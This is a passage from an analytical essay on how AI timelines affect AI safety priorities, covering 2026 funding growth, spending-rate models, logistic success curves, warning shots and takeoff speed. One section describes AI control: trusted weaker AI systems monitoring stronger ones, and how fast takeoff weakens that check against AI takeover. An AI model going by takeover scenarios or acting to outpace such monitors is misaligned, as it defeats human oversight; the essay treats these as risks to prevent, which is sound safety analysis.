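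People disagree about whether short timelines are hopeless because they disagree about how much anyone knows about the difficulty of the problem. Suppose someone is sure that making AI safe will take between 5,000 and 20,000 person-years. If the early scenario allows only 1,000, adding 10 more does nothing for the chance of success. In a late scenario with 10,000, adding 10 would raise that chance by about 0.07 percentage points, assuming that equal proportional steps within the range are equally likely. On this view, the neglect argument fails completely. The commenter replied that such a view requires overconfidence about the difficulty, which seems right for the safety problem as a whole. The reply is less convincing for a single project with a known minimum duration, such as a four-year degree.

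### Money and attention in 2026

A few years ago, short-timeline scenarios lacked nearly every kind of resource, but funding, at least, has since grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed more in August alone than in all of 2025.

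Other funders have grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for 13 funders that add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The increase is somewhat uncertain because some money is counted twice, two funders have no figure for 2025, and the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, but the total has probably about tripled in a year.

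The number of people has grown more slowly. One count found about 400 full-time staff at AI safety organisations in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, growth of roughly 40% a year. The count misses many people doing safety work elsewhere, especially in universities. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on what it can achieve. Its recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise sit unused. A recruiter has a reason to stress the shortage, but the spending and staffing figures also suggest there is one.

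People with the right skills may neglect the early scenarios much more than funders do. Forethought expects talent to be the limiting factor if AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, since new organisations would have little time to absorb tens of billions of dollars. An experienced researcher who can start next week may therefore have good reason to work on the early scenario, even if an extra dollar would do more in a later one.

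More people are also thinking about the early scenarios. In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Some of this extra effort may only match the shift towards earlier forecasts. If a scenario's probability and the effort aimed at it both double, an extra month of work on it is worth the same as before, assuming logarithmic returns.

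Governments have added less to AI safety work than headlines about AI might suggest. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. The government programmes Manifund describes are also small compared with private giving. The Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute has just over £27 million, part of it from companies and charities, and a joint programme of two US agencies offers university researchers awards of about $1.5 million. These are individual programmes, so they don't show total government spending.

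If annual effort doubles now and stays doubled, an extra month of work loses half its value in both early and late scenarios, so the ratio between the two values stays the same. The ratio changes with how effort grows or shrinks afterwards. The illustrative figures below compare AI arriving after 3 years with AI arriving after 15, counting only future work.

| Annual effort from now on | Total before late AI, as a multiple of total before early AI |
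|---|---|
| Stays constant | 5 |
| Grows by 20% a year | About 20 |
| Halves after three years and stays there | 3 |

Past work that helps in both scenarios brings these multiples closer to 1. If that work equals three years of current effort, for example, the multiple of 5 falls to 3. The field's past growth has therefore weakened the premise a little, but continued growth would strengthen it.

Much more money may become available. Smith reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger estimates that this would lead to donations of around $40 billion a year if donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Only part of this would go to AI safety, and Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, asks how much the field could use well. If AI arrives in 2028, grantees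 will have had time to use very little of the money. A late scenario could benefit from many years of such giving, so the new money would make early scenarios more neglected by comparison.

### What a slump would do

Those donations depend on AI companies keeping their value, so a slump could leave the late scenarios neglected instead. Forethought thinks longer timelines make it more likely that an AI winter, a period when progress and investment stall, would lower the valuations of today's leading AI companies. Part of the safety community's wealth is invested in those companies. Over a long enough period, the movement could also lose its resources or fade away. The forum essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts that funding would survive a crash, though the idea of imminent AGI might lose credibility.

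Even a modest chance of a slump in effort matters a lot in Cotton-Barratt's first model, because the value of an extra month depends on the average of 1/r, not on average effort. Suppose a late scenario normally receives 10 times as much total effort as an early one, but has a 20% chance of receiving only twice as much. Its average effort falls only from 10 to 8.4 times the early scenario's, but the advantage of working on the early scenario falls from a factor of 10 to about 5.6, because an extra month would be so valuable after a slump.

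But much of the response to a slump can wait until one happens. A researcher who works on the early scenario now can switch to the later ones if AI does not arrive early, and fewer people will be working on them then. She only needs to act beforehand to protect things that would be hard to rebuild, such as a team of specialists or a financial reserve.

Work on early scenarios could leave the field worse off if AI doesn't come early. Cotton-Barratt worried that if such work became too prominent and made AI seem certain to come soon, the field would look silly when it didn't, and would struggle to get attention for later risks. He thought people could guard against this. The damage would depend partly on how people had described the odds. A funder who says that AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 has not misled anyone if it hasn't arrived by then.

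## Which work and spending gain from having more time?

If transformative AI is 15 years away instead of two, some work to prepare for it gains far more from the extra years than other work. Ord's 2014 essay on timing gives four reasons for doing some work early: it has to happen in sequence, its effects multiply, it changes the direction of later work, or it permanently makes people and organisations more capable.

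### Sequence, growth, direction and skill

Ord uses "serial depth" for the number of stages that must follow one another. A research programme with four such stages of two years each takes eight years, and hiring more people won't get it done in three. Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others. He didn't know how early sequential research has to start, and the business examples he had seen involved a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, serial depth gives a 20-year scenario little advantage over a five-year one.

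Growth can matter much more. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster because recruits bring in other recruits. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, resources multiply by 1.2 to 1.6 in two years, by 2.6 to 9.3 in ten, and by 6.7 to 87 in twenty. Even at the top rate, Ord's hundredfold return would take about 21 years.

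These multiples overstate an extra recruiter's effect if growth eventually stops, and Ord expects a movement to level off once it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. If early recruiting brings the whole growth curve forward by a month, the field still levels off at the same size, so the total gain is roughly one month of work by the full-sized field. That could still be a lot of work, but the gain doesn't keep compounding. Ord also warns that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

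Course setting means working out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. In Ord's example, a movement trains specialists in one risk when it should be building more general skills. The sooner it corrects this, the more years of work improve. If a correction makes 500 people 10% more effective, it adds the equivalent of 100 person-years of work if AI arrives after two years and 750 if AI arrives after 15.

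Skill also lasts, but acquiring it takes time away from other work. Someone who trains for four years and is then twice as productive breaks even if AI arrives after eight years. She breaks even after six years if the training makes her three times as productive, and after 20 years if it makes her only 25% more productive. Organisations can improve in the same way, and Ord describes one that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 and keeps that ability.

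A field needs to do some research early, even if it puts growth first. Ord accepts that early research is necessary to win academic credibility and hold a movement together. A commenter added that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like talking about it.

### Slow projects that may finish too late

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists work that produces results only after some years: founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, doing a doctorate, making a major career change, rising through a large organisation or government, and training students. Forethought adds outreach to high school and college students, and support for candidates in state elections who might later win more influential offices.

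Ord's evidence comes largely from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how large the payoff can be, but they are all successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects work.

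Ord used to think it was too late to write another book, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication and at least a year for readers to respond. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. It would keep only half on Greenblatt's forecast, which gives a 50% chance of full automation of AI R&D within five years.

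Keeping 80% of its value doesn't make the book the best use of five years. Its author could do something that helps sooner, and Ord acknowledges that direct work may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. The following break-even rule is an original calculation, not one of Ord's. Let immediate work be worth 1 in late scenarios and m in early ones, and let a slow project be worth k in late scenarios and nothing in early ones. The slow project does more expected good if

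k > (P_early × m + P_late) / P_late

where P_early is the chance that AI arrives before the project pays off, and P_late is the chance that it doesn't. The table shows how large k has to be.

| Chance that AI arrives first | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 61 |

Cotton-Barratt's two models give the values 3 and 15 for the advantage of early scenarios, before multiplying by the probability of those scenarios. His respondents were comparing different periods, so the values are only illustrations here.

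With Ord's 20% and m = 3, the book has to do 1.75 times as much good in late scenarios as the immediate work would. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a best option is often several times better than the runner-up. His guess is plausible in the top row of the table. In the middle row, with m = 3, the slow project has to be four times as good, and in the bottom row very few projects would be good enough. The guess therefore depends heavily on his fairly late timelines.

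Many slow projects do some good before they finish, which makes the test easier to pass. A doctoral student, for example, might publish a useful result in her second year. If the project is worth s in early scenarios instead of nothing, m − s replaces m in the formula. With a 50% chance of early AI and m = 3, a project with s = 1 needs a k of 3 instead of 4.

But a project that passes the test may not need to start now. If AI comes in 2045, an eight-year project could start in 2036 and still finish in time. Waiting makes the project too late if AI arrives between the earlier finishing date and the later one. On the distribution by presidential term that Ord gives for Kokotajlo, a project that finishes in January 2033 has a 37% chance of being in time. If it starts and finishes four years later, the chance falls to 24%. The delay therefore reduces the project's expected value by about a third,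 and also loses whatever good it would have done in the extra four years.

A researcher could spend the next four years on early scenarios and begin a slow project only if AI hasn't arrived by then. This plan suits projects that will be about as easy to start in 2030 as today. It is worse for recruitment, because a four-year delay also means four years without compounding.

### Does work on short timelines carry over to long ones?

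Starting with the early scenarios is more attractive if the work stays useful when AI comes late. Greenblatt, in his reply to *Broad Timelines*, expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones and usually to do little harm there. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well in practice. This is partly because people can build on a finished fast project if AI arrives late, whereas a slow project may have nothing ready if AI arrives early. Forethought also points out that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

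Researchers may stay useful longer than their results. Ord notes that large language models and the transformer design behind them did not exist nine years before he was writing, and the next nine years could change AI just as much. If a new kind of system replaces language models, techniques built for them may be useless.

Cook and Corlouer guessed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that only 1–30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. If the research loses value at a steady rate over those 28 years, 19–65% of its value would remain after ten years. For safety research as a whole, they assumed a loss of 3% a year, which would leave about 74% after ten years. Greenblatt's claim could therefore be roughly right if AI arrives in the mid-2030s and wrong if it arrives in 2050.

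The break-even rule shows who needs to care about this. It assumed that immediate work is worth 1 in late scenarios. If work aimed at the early scenario is worth only t there, the slow project has to beat

t + m × P_early / P_late

With a 20% chance of early AI and m = 3, this is 1.75 if everything carries over but 0.85 if only a tenth does, so the slow project then needs less than half as much value. With a 50% chance, the figure falls only from 4 to 3.1. Transfer therefore matters a great deal to people who think AI will probably come late. Greenblatt gives early AI a high probability and expects to have more influence over it, so he could defend his focus on short timelines even if most of the work went out of date.

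Some safety researchers would expect the loss to be large, because they think research is worth far more close to the event. One commenter in a forum debate about the pace of AI development thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done nearer to a catastrophe, although the difference in average value was smaller. If a year of research near the end is worth two years now, gaining six months later makes up for losing a year now. If it is worth ten, gaining about five weeks is enough.

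Like Ord's point about nearsightedness, this favours research now for scenarios in the next few years, but training people and saving money for scenarios in the 2040s. The tenfold figure is an impression, as was Ord's similar figure in 2014. Nobody seems to have tested either by checking how much of the last decade's safety research people still use.

### How fast should a funder spend?

A funder can invest the money it doesn't spend and have more later, but if AI arrives first, the savings may come too late to help. Cook and Corlouer built a model to find the best pace for a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The model follows three quantities: money (M), safety research (R) and influence over how AGI is developed (I). Each year the funder spends an amount a on research and b on influence. With the central estimates filled in, the rates of change are

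M′ = rM − a − b

R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here r is the growth rate of the funder's capital, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3, so doubling the spending in a given year produces only 23% more research. Influence is harder to keep, since half of it disappears in about 2.8 years. It also becomes more expensive as competition grows, which the factor c represents. Cook and Corlouer estimate that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy 2% as much.

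Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given time is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises around it. This makes an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness achieves most in the middle and little at either end. The funder chooses its spending over time to maximise

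U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) describes the funder's AI timelines and d is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other disasters that would make the work irrelevant.

The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. Two cells contain ranges because Cook and Corlouer's text gives more than one figure.

| Difficulty of the problem (chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
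|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the actual rate was at most 3%. If the problem is harder, funders should spend faster when AGI is close, because they have no time to grow their capital first, and slower when AGI is further away, because their savings might grow enough to reach the level of spending at which extra money helps most.

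The pace of spending matters most to funders who expect AGI soon. Compared with spending 4% of capital every year, the best schedule raises the value of U by 12–39% when the median AGI forecast is 2030, but by only 2–12% when it is 2050. In the model, saving for late scenarios is rarely the best choice for a funder who expects AGI soon. Fast spending is sometimes best even with a 2050 median, when research can't make up for a lack of influence and influence is about to become expensive.

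### Why a rival model recommends 5% or less

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model. Once a decade, funders decide how much of a fixed stock of capital to spend on safety research, and the rest earns a market return. Nobody knows how much research is necessary. If the funders haven't paid for enough by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funders' benefit is the logarithm of their remaining capital.

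With a median AGI date of around 2050, spending in this model peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the funders spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is a decade away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. The recommended spending rate is therefore higher in both models when timelines are shorter, but for AGI about a decade away it is 5% in this model and 25–35% in the other.

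Much of the gap comes from what each model assumes about leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it no value. An earlier version of the other model also gave it none, which led to far higher spending each decade, sometimes of everything at once. The model's author added a value for leftover money because, if money has only one use in a model, the result will obviously be to spend a lot on it.

That is a fair reason to change the model, but the logarithm is a poor way to do it. Because extinction counts as zero, the answer depends on the unit in which the funders count their money. If they have 100 units and spend half, the value of surviving falls from ln 100, about 4.6, to ln 50, about 3.9, so the spending is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of survival by at least 1.18. If they count the same money in units a million times smaller, the required multiplier falls to 1.04. The value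 of everyone's survival also hardly depends on how much money one group of donors has left. The 5% ceiling therefore deserves little weight, and a funder would do better to estimate what its money could achieve on other causes and use that as the threshold, as in the pandemic example earlier.

The models also differ in how money turns into results. In the rival model, funders can instantly convert any sum into research, so they lose nothing by waiting and then spending heavily all at once. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending heavily all at once is inefficient, which favours spreading the money over more years. Their funder also has to buy influence, which the rival model leaves out.

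Cook and Corlouer's higher figures are fragile too. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The growth rate now looks especially unreliable. They estimated that the effective altruism community's capital had grown by 21% a year since 2015, to $32.3 billion. But $17 billion of this was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of the model's publication. Without his fortune, growth was about 6% a year. When they tested a growth rate of 5%, the model recommended slower spending, though still faster than funders were spending at the time. It also recommended saving more when the starting capital was smaller.

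Another version, published in November 2022, replaced most of the single estimates with ranges. Its best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and its best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much closer to the rival model's than the original 35% was. They come from a small number of simulation runs. They also average over uncertain timelines, so a funder confident that AI is close would still want to spend faster.

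Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially if timelines are long, is that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. Universities and companies might do most of the necessary work by 2050 whatever the funder does.

### What money can buy at the end

Money saved for late scenarios is worth more if funders can still use it shortly before AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer tested this by adding a warning period. Compared with no warning, U rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over the last year. U rose even though they assumed that doubling late spending on research would produce less than 4% more research, because perhaps only a few people inside the leading company would have the necessary access.

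Forethought is more optimistic about late spending if takeoff is slow, because a funder might then be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. Once a system could do a given job, the funder could run as many copies as it could afford, without having to find or train anyone. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower on longer timelines, which is a reason to save for those scenarios in particular. This approach depends on AI companies selling access to their best systems and on people being able to check the systems' work.

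Both spending models also have versions in which people are the scarce resource. In Cook and Corlouer's version, a movement has a stock of skills, people and trust that initially grows by 40% a year. It can use up some of this stock on direct work, which goes out of date quickly. If the median AI timeline is 2040 or 2050, the movement should initially use at most about 3% of the stock a year, compared with 5–10% if the median is 2030.

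The rival model leads to more extreme advice. In a comment under *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the model's author considers a field with 1% of the labour it needs, a 20% annual return on recruiting and training, and a median date of 2050. Under the model, everyone should recruit and train until 2050 before anyone does research. The field would take about 25 years to grow a hundredfold at that rate, so following this advice in effect means giving up on the half of the probability that lies before 2050. The author wasn't sure the model handled labour correctly, and the advice depends on the field having so little of the labour it needs.

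### How fast funders are spending now

Cook and Corlouer estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, at most 2.6% of the capital they assumed it would devote to the subject. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, over 12 times as much. Its spending rate has risen unless its capital for AI has grown equally fast, although it may pay out some of these commitments over several years. The current rate depends on the size of that capital. Spending $1 billion a year would use 5% of $20 billion, but 35% of about $2.9 billion.

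Donors who may soon become rich from shares in AI companies could give faster. If they give away a tenth of their assets each year, as Berger assumes, that will be twice the rival model's maximum rate and slightly above the rate Cook and Corlouer recommend up to 2030 in their later version.

A funder that accepts a high spending target may still be unable to reach it. Coefficient Giving, for example, already finds staff time its main constraint. The rival model's author similarly argued that the best spending rate hardly matters if there aren't enough good projects to fund, unless funders can expand the supply. A funder that wants to spend 10% of its capital a year but can spend only 3% well should first pay for hiring grantmakers and helping new organisations start. The sooner it expects AI, the less time it has to do this.

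## Does a scenario's risk of disaster make effort there count for more or less?

People who agree on whether AI is more dangerous if it arrives early or late can still draw opposite conclusions about which timelines to work on. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* describes two opposed rules. Under one, "Firefighting", people should work on the timelines where the danger is. If disaster is unlikely overall, much of the danger probably lies in unusually short timelines. The typical disaster might then come at the 20th percentile of a forecaster's timelines, the date by which they give AI only a 20% chance of having arrived.

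"Playing to your outs" means focusing on scenarios where success is still possible, as a card player who is losing might plan around the cards that could still win the game (the "outs"). If disaster is very likely, humanity may survive mostly in scenarios where AI arrives late, so effort might achieve more in those scenarios.

### The logistic success curve

Both rules follow from a single model, which takes its name from a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Let p be the chance of a good outcome in a given scenario. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The model assumes that a unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) writes this as

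p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B + αE)))

where E is the extra effort, B is the logarithm of the odds without it, and α measures how strongly effort acts on them. The gain from a little more effort is α × p(1 − p).

| Chance of success, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

As in Cook and Corlouer's spending model, effort achieves most when the chance of avoiding disaster is in the middle range. If that chance is near zero, the problem is so hard that a little more work rarely makes the difference, and if it is near 100%, things will almost certainly go well without the extra work.

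Firefighting uses only the factor 1 − p, the risk of disaster, while playing to one's outs uses only p. When risk is low in every scenario, p is always close to 1, so the comparison depends almost entirely on 1 − p. When risk is high in every scenario, 1 − p hardly differs between them, so the comparison depends on p instead. In both rows of the table below, the early scenario is riskier.

| Overall risk | Success if AI comes early | Success if AI comes late | Influence, early to late |
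|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 95% | 3.4 to 1 |
| High | 2% | 10% | 1 to 4.6 |

Suppose early AI has a probability of 20%. In the low-risk row, half of the total risk of disaster then comes from the early scenario, as in Delaney's example. Multiplying influence by probability gives the early scenario about 46% of the total weight, which is much more than its 20% probability but slightly less than the late scenario's weight. In the high-risk row, the early scenario gets only about 5% of the weight.

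Greenblatt gives the danger of short timelines as one reason to focus on them, because he thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work. He adds that this depends on his views about risk, and in the model it does. If α is the same in both scenarios, the riskier one offers more influence whenever the two risks add up to less than 100%. The riskier scenario therefore offers more if the risks are 60% and 20%, but the safer one offers more if they are 90% and 60%.

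Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines somewhat stronger overall, and suggests focusing on scenarios where AI arrives at about the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution. This suggestion also accounts for neglectedness, careers and politics, so it isn't an estimate of what risk alone implies.

### Kokotajlo's warning shots

A warning shot is an accident that alerts people to the danger while there is still time to act. In the 2020 thread, Kokotajlo called warning shots "our best hope". The commenter who had questioned his influence pointed out that he couldn't control whether they happened. Kokotajlo replied that he also couldn't control whether a black hole was heading for Earth, but could reasonably act as if none was, since everyone was doomed if one was.

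He thought something similar might hold, to a lesser extent, for warning shots. If the chance of success was 1% without them and 10% with them, he would probably do more good by focusing on the scenarios that had them. On the logistic curve, the same effort achieves about nine times as much in those scenarios (0.09/0.0099). Work that would raise a 10% chance by 1 percentage point would raise a 1% chance by only about 0.11 points.

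Kokotajlo still has to multiply each figure by the probability of its scenarios. If the probability of warning shots is 20%, scenarios with them are worth 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, and scenarios without them are worth 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008. The two are equal when the probability of warning shots is about 10%. If it is lower, he should prioritise the scenarios without them, even though each month of work there achieves much less.

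The calculation also assumes that α is the same with and without warning shots, which may be wrong. A policy researcher might get a meeting with a minister only after an accident, which would make the advantage larger than ninefold. The commenter, by contrast, expected to have by far the most influence if a new technical insight led to a fast takeoff, because he thought finding such an insight was easier than changing how society behaves. Fast takeoffs probably bring fewer warning shots, so he might be right to prefer the scenarios that Kokotajlo set aside.

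### When effort works differently

Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. The effect of risk therefore depends on what the work does.

| What a unit of effort does | Where it achieves most |
|---|---|
| Adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of success | Equally everywhere |
| Removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk | In the riskier scenario |
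| Raises the chance of success by a fixed fraction of itself | In the safer scenario |
| Multiplies the odds by a fixed factor | Where the chance is closest to 50% |

If returns are linear, as in the first row, the level of risk doesn't change how much a given effort achieves until there is no risk left to remove. This limit matters in a low-risk scenario, because nobody can take 5 percentage points off a 2% risk. Forethought similarly argues in its note on leverage that the lower risk on longer timelines leaves less for anyone to reduce.

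The second row would apply to a safeguard that stops one in ten attempted takeovers, if a single attempt is the only obstacle to a good outcome. The third applies when several things must all go right. Suppose success requires a working safety technique, a company willing to use it and rivals who don't race ahead. Making the company 10% more likely to use the technique then raises the overall chance of success by 10% of its current value, which is a small gain if the other two conditions will probably fail. Two researchers could therefore agree about the risk in every scenario and still disagree about where to work, because one is building a safeguard and the other is persuading a company to use a safety technique.

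Some problems are lumpy, meaning that partial progress achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt models them with a threshold, D, the resources needed to solve the problem completely. Suppose everyone knows that D is 5,000 person-years, and that one scenario was going to receive 4,995 and another 500, so both would have failed. Ten more person-years would rescue the first scenario but do nothing for the second.

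In practice nobody knows D, and uncertainty about it smooths the step into a curve, though not necessarily a logistic one. In the earlier example with a range of 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, a scenario that receives 1,000 has a 25% chance of success and one that receives 10,000 has a 50% chance. An extra person-year is worth ten times as much in the first scenario, because that scenario receives a tenth as much work. The logistic formula with equal α would instead make an extra person-year worth 1.3 times as much in the second.

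The value of extra work therefore depends on why a scenario is safer. Suppose the odds of success are proportional to the total work done before AI arrives. If warning shots raise the chance of success from 1% to 10% by making the problem easier, with the total work unchanged, Kokotajlo's ninefold advantage remains. If they do so only by attracting 11 times as much work from other people, an extra month of work is instead worth about 1.2 times as much in the scenario *without* warning shots. Real warning shots would probably both make the problem easier and attract more work.

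### Being unsure how risky a scenario is

The p in the formula is the chance a well-informed observer would give, which can differ from the researcher's own estimate. Forethought illustrates this with a campaign for a city council bill that has even odds of passing. If the council members are undecided, lobbying them may change the result. If they will follow the mayor, who has already made a decision the campaigner doesn't know, lobbying them probably won't change it.

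In the logistic model, uncertainty about p always lowers expected influence for a given average chance of success:

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p

where m is the average value of p. If p is certainly 50%, the result is 0.25. If p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average is still 50%, but the result falls to 0.0475. A researcher who puts the chance of success at 50% in both the early and the late scenario may therefore have five times as much influence in the one she understands better.

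It isn't obvious which one that is. Early AI is easier to study in advance, but studying it may not show her whether the risk is 5% or 95%. Forethought argues that people know more about survival than about many other questions about the long-term future. Nuclear near misses, for example, are evidence that survival isn't guaranteed. That evidence applies to both early and late scenarios, so it does little to distinguish them.

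Uncertainty also matters to pessimists. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of success is 1%, but allows a 10% chance that it is 30%. Her average p(1 − p) is about 0.03, three times what it would be if she were certain of the 1%. About 70% of this average comes from the 30% case. She should therefore check that her work would still help if the problem is easier than she thinks.

### Do longer timelines mean a faster takeoff?

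Applying this to timelines requires knowing whether early or late scenarios are riskier, which depends largely on how fast takeoff would be. In 2020 Kokotajlo expected a faster takeoff on longer timelines. One reason was hardware overhang, meaning that computing power accumulates while software lags behind, and a new kind of AI could use it all at once. He also thought that the later AI arrived, the more likely a new insight was to have triggered it. Fast takeoffs would bring fewer warning shots, so this was a reason to expect more influence in early scenarios.

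In their 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor expect the opposite. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improves fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff would rely mainly on software. They add that if each improvement in AI is hard, expensive or slow to achieve, AI will both arrive later and take off more slowly.

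They also explain why a fast takeoff is more dangerous. The most promising ways of preventing AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to keep stronger ones in check. The trusted systems can monitor the stronger ones, help train them, secure important computer systems against attack and contribute to safety research. This works less well in a fast takeoff, because new systems quickly become much more capable than the trusted ones. People also have less time to react.

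Economic growth gives another reason to expect a fast takeoff if AI arrives early. A slow takeoff should speed up growth for some years before AI reaches human level. If that level is only a few years away and growth still looks normal, little time remains for a gradual build-up. But someone who is confident that takeoff will be slow can instead conclude from normal growth that AI is further away than it seems.

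If faster takeoffs are riskier, the two positions have these implications:

| Takeoff on longer timelines | More influence if disaster is unlikely overall | More influence if disaster is likely overall |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, as Kokotajlo expected in 2020 | Late scenarios | Early scenarios |
| Slower, as MacAskill and Taylor expect | Early scenarios | Late scenarios |

Kokotajlo, using odds of 1% and 10%, belongs in the top right of the table. Greenblatt belongs in the bottom left, because he thinks that short timelines are riskier and that effort counts for more in riskier worlds. Both favour early scenarios, but their arguments don't count as two separate reasons to do so, because Kokotajlo's depends on early AI being safer and Greenblatt's on its being more dangerous.

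MacAskill and Taylor's reasons seem stronger if AI keeps improving steadily at a slower pace. Kokotajlo's seem stronger if progress stalls and a new kind of AI then arrives when computing power is plentiful. A planner can weigh these late scenarios separately. Suppose that, if AI comes late, there is a 70% chance of steady progress, with a 90% chance of success, and a 30% chance of a sudden new kind of AI, with a 40% chance of success. Multiplying each scenario's probability by p(1 − p), where p is its chance of success, gives 0.063 for steady progress and 0.072 for the sudden change. The less likely scenario therefore scores slightly higher, but only if α is equal in both. A researcher whose techniques work only on today's systems would still have more influence under steady progress.

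A new kind of AI might also be harder to make safe. MacAskill and Taylor note that current systems, unlike an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games, gain a deep understanding of human values from human writing, which may make them relatively easy to train to act on those values. AI that arrives early would probably resemble current systems, so this is a reason to think short timelines are less dangerous. MacAskill and Taylor still conclude that risk is probably lower on longer timelines, because the world would have more knowledge and resources and takeoff would be slower.

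### Several convenient assumptions at once

Playing to one's outs is easy to misuse. A researcher who thinks disaster is nearly certain may reason that any hope depends on her plan working, and then assume whatever the plan needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, warned against this habit in his "Death with Dignity" post from April Fools' Day 2022. He thought that if humanity survived, it would probably be partly through unexpected good luck, which was much less likely to be the particular miracle somebody had been counting on. He wrote that people who planned around their own miracle had "walked out of the reality where any actual positive miracles might occur".

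Suppose a plan works only if there are warning shots (20% likely), the leading company cooperates (30%), today's safety techniques still apply (40%) and takeoff is slow (50%). If these conditions are independent, the chance of all four is 1.2%. Suppose also that the chance of success, p, is 50% when all four hold and 1% otherwise, and that the value of effort is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. Work that helps only when all four hold is then worth 0.012 × 0.25 = 0.003, while work that is equally effective everywhere is worth about 0.0128. The specialised plan therefore has to be more than four times as effective in its own scenario as the general work to be the better choice.

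The four assumptions may not be independent, though. A slow takeoff makes warning shots more likely, and a warning shot might persuade the company to cooperate. Warning shots might still have a 20% chance, while the other three conditions have chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, each given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four would then rise to 6.7%, making the specialised plan worth about 0.017 and work that helps everywhere about 0.026. To match that work, the plan would need to be only about 1.6 times as effective where it works.

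Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The logistic curve becomes a straight line on that scale, so progress stays visible even when the probability of survival is close to zero. Log odds of *overall* survival rank plans in the same order as the probability does. But a planner should average the probabilities across scenarios before converting to log odds. If the planner averaged log odds instead, an improvement from 1% to 2% in one scenario would count about as much as one from 50% to 67% in another equally likely scenario, although the second adds 17 times as much to the overall chance of survival.

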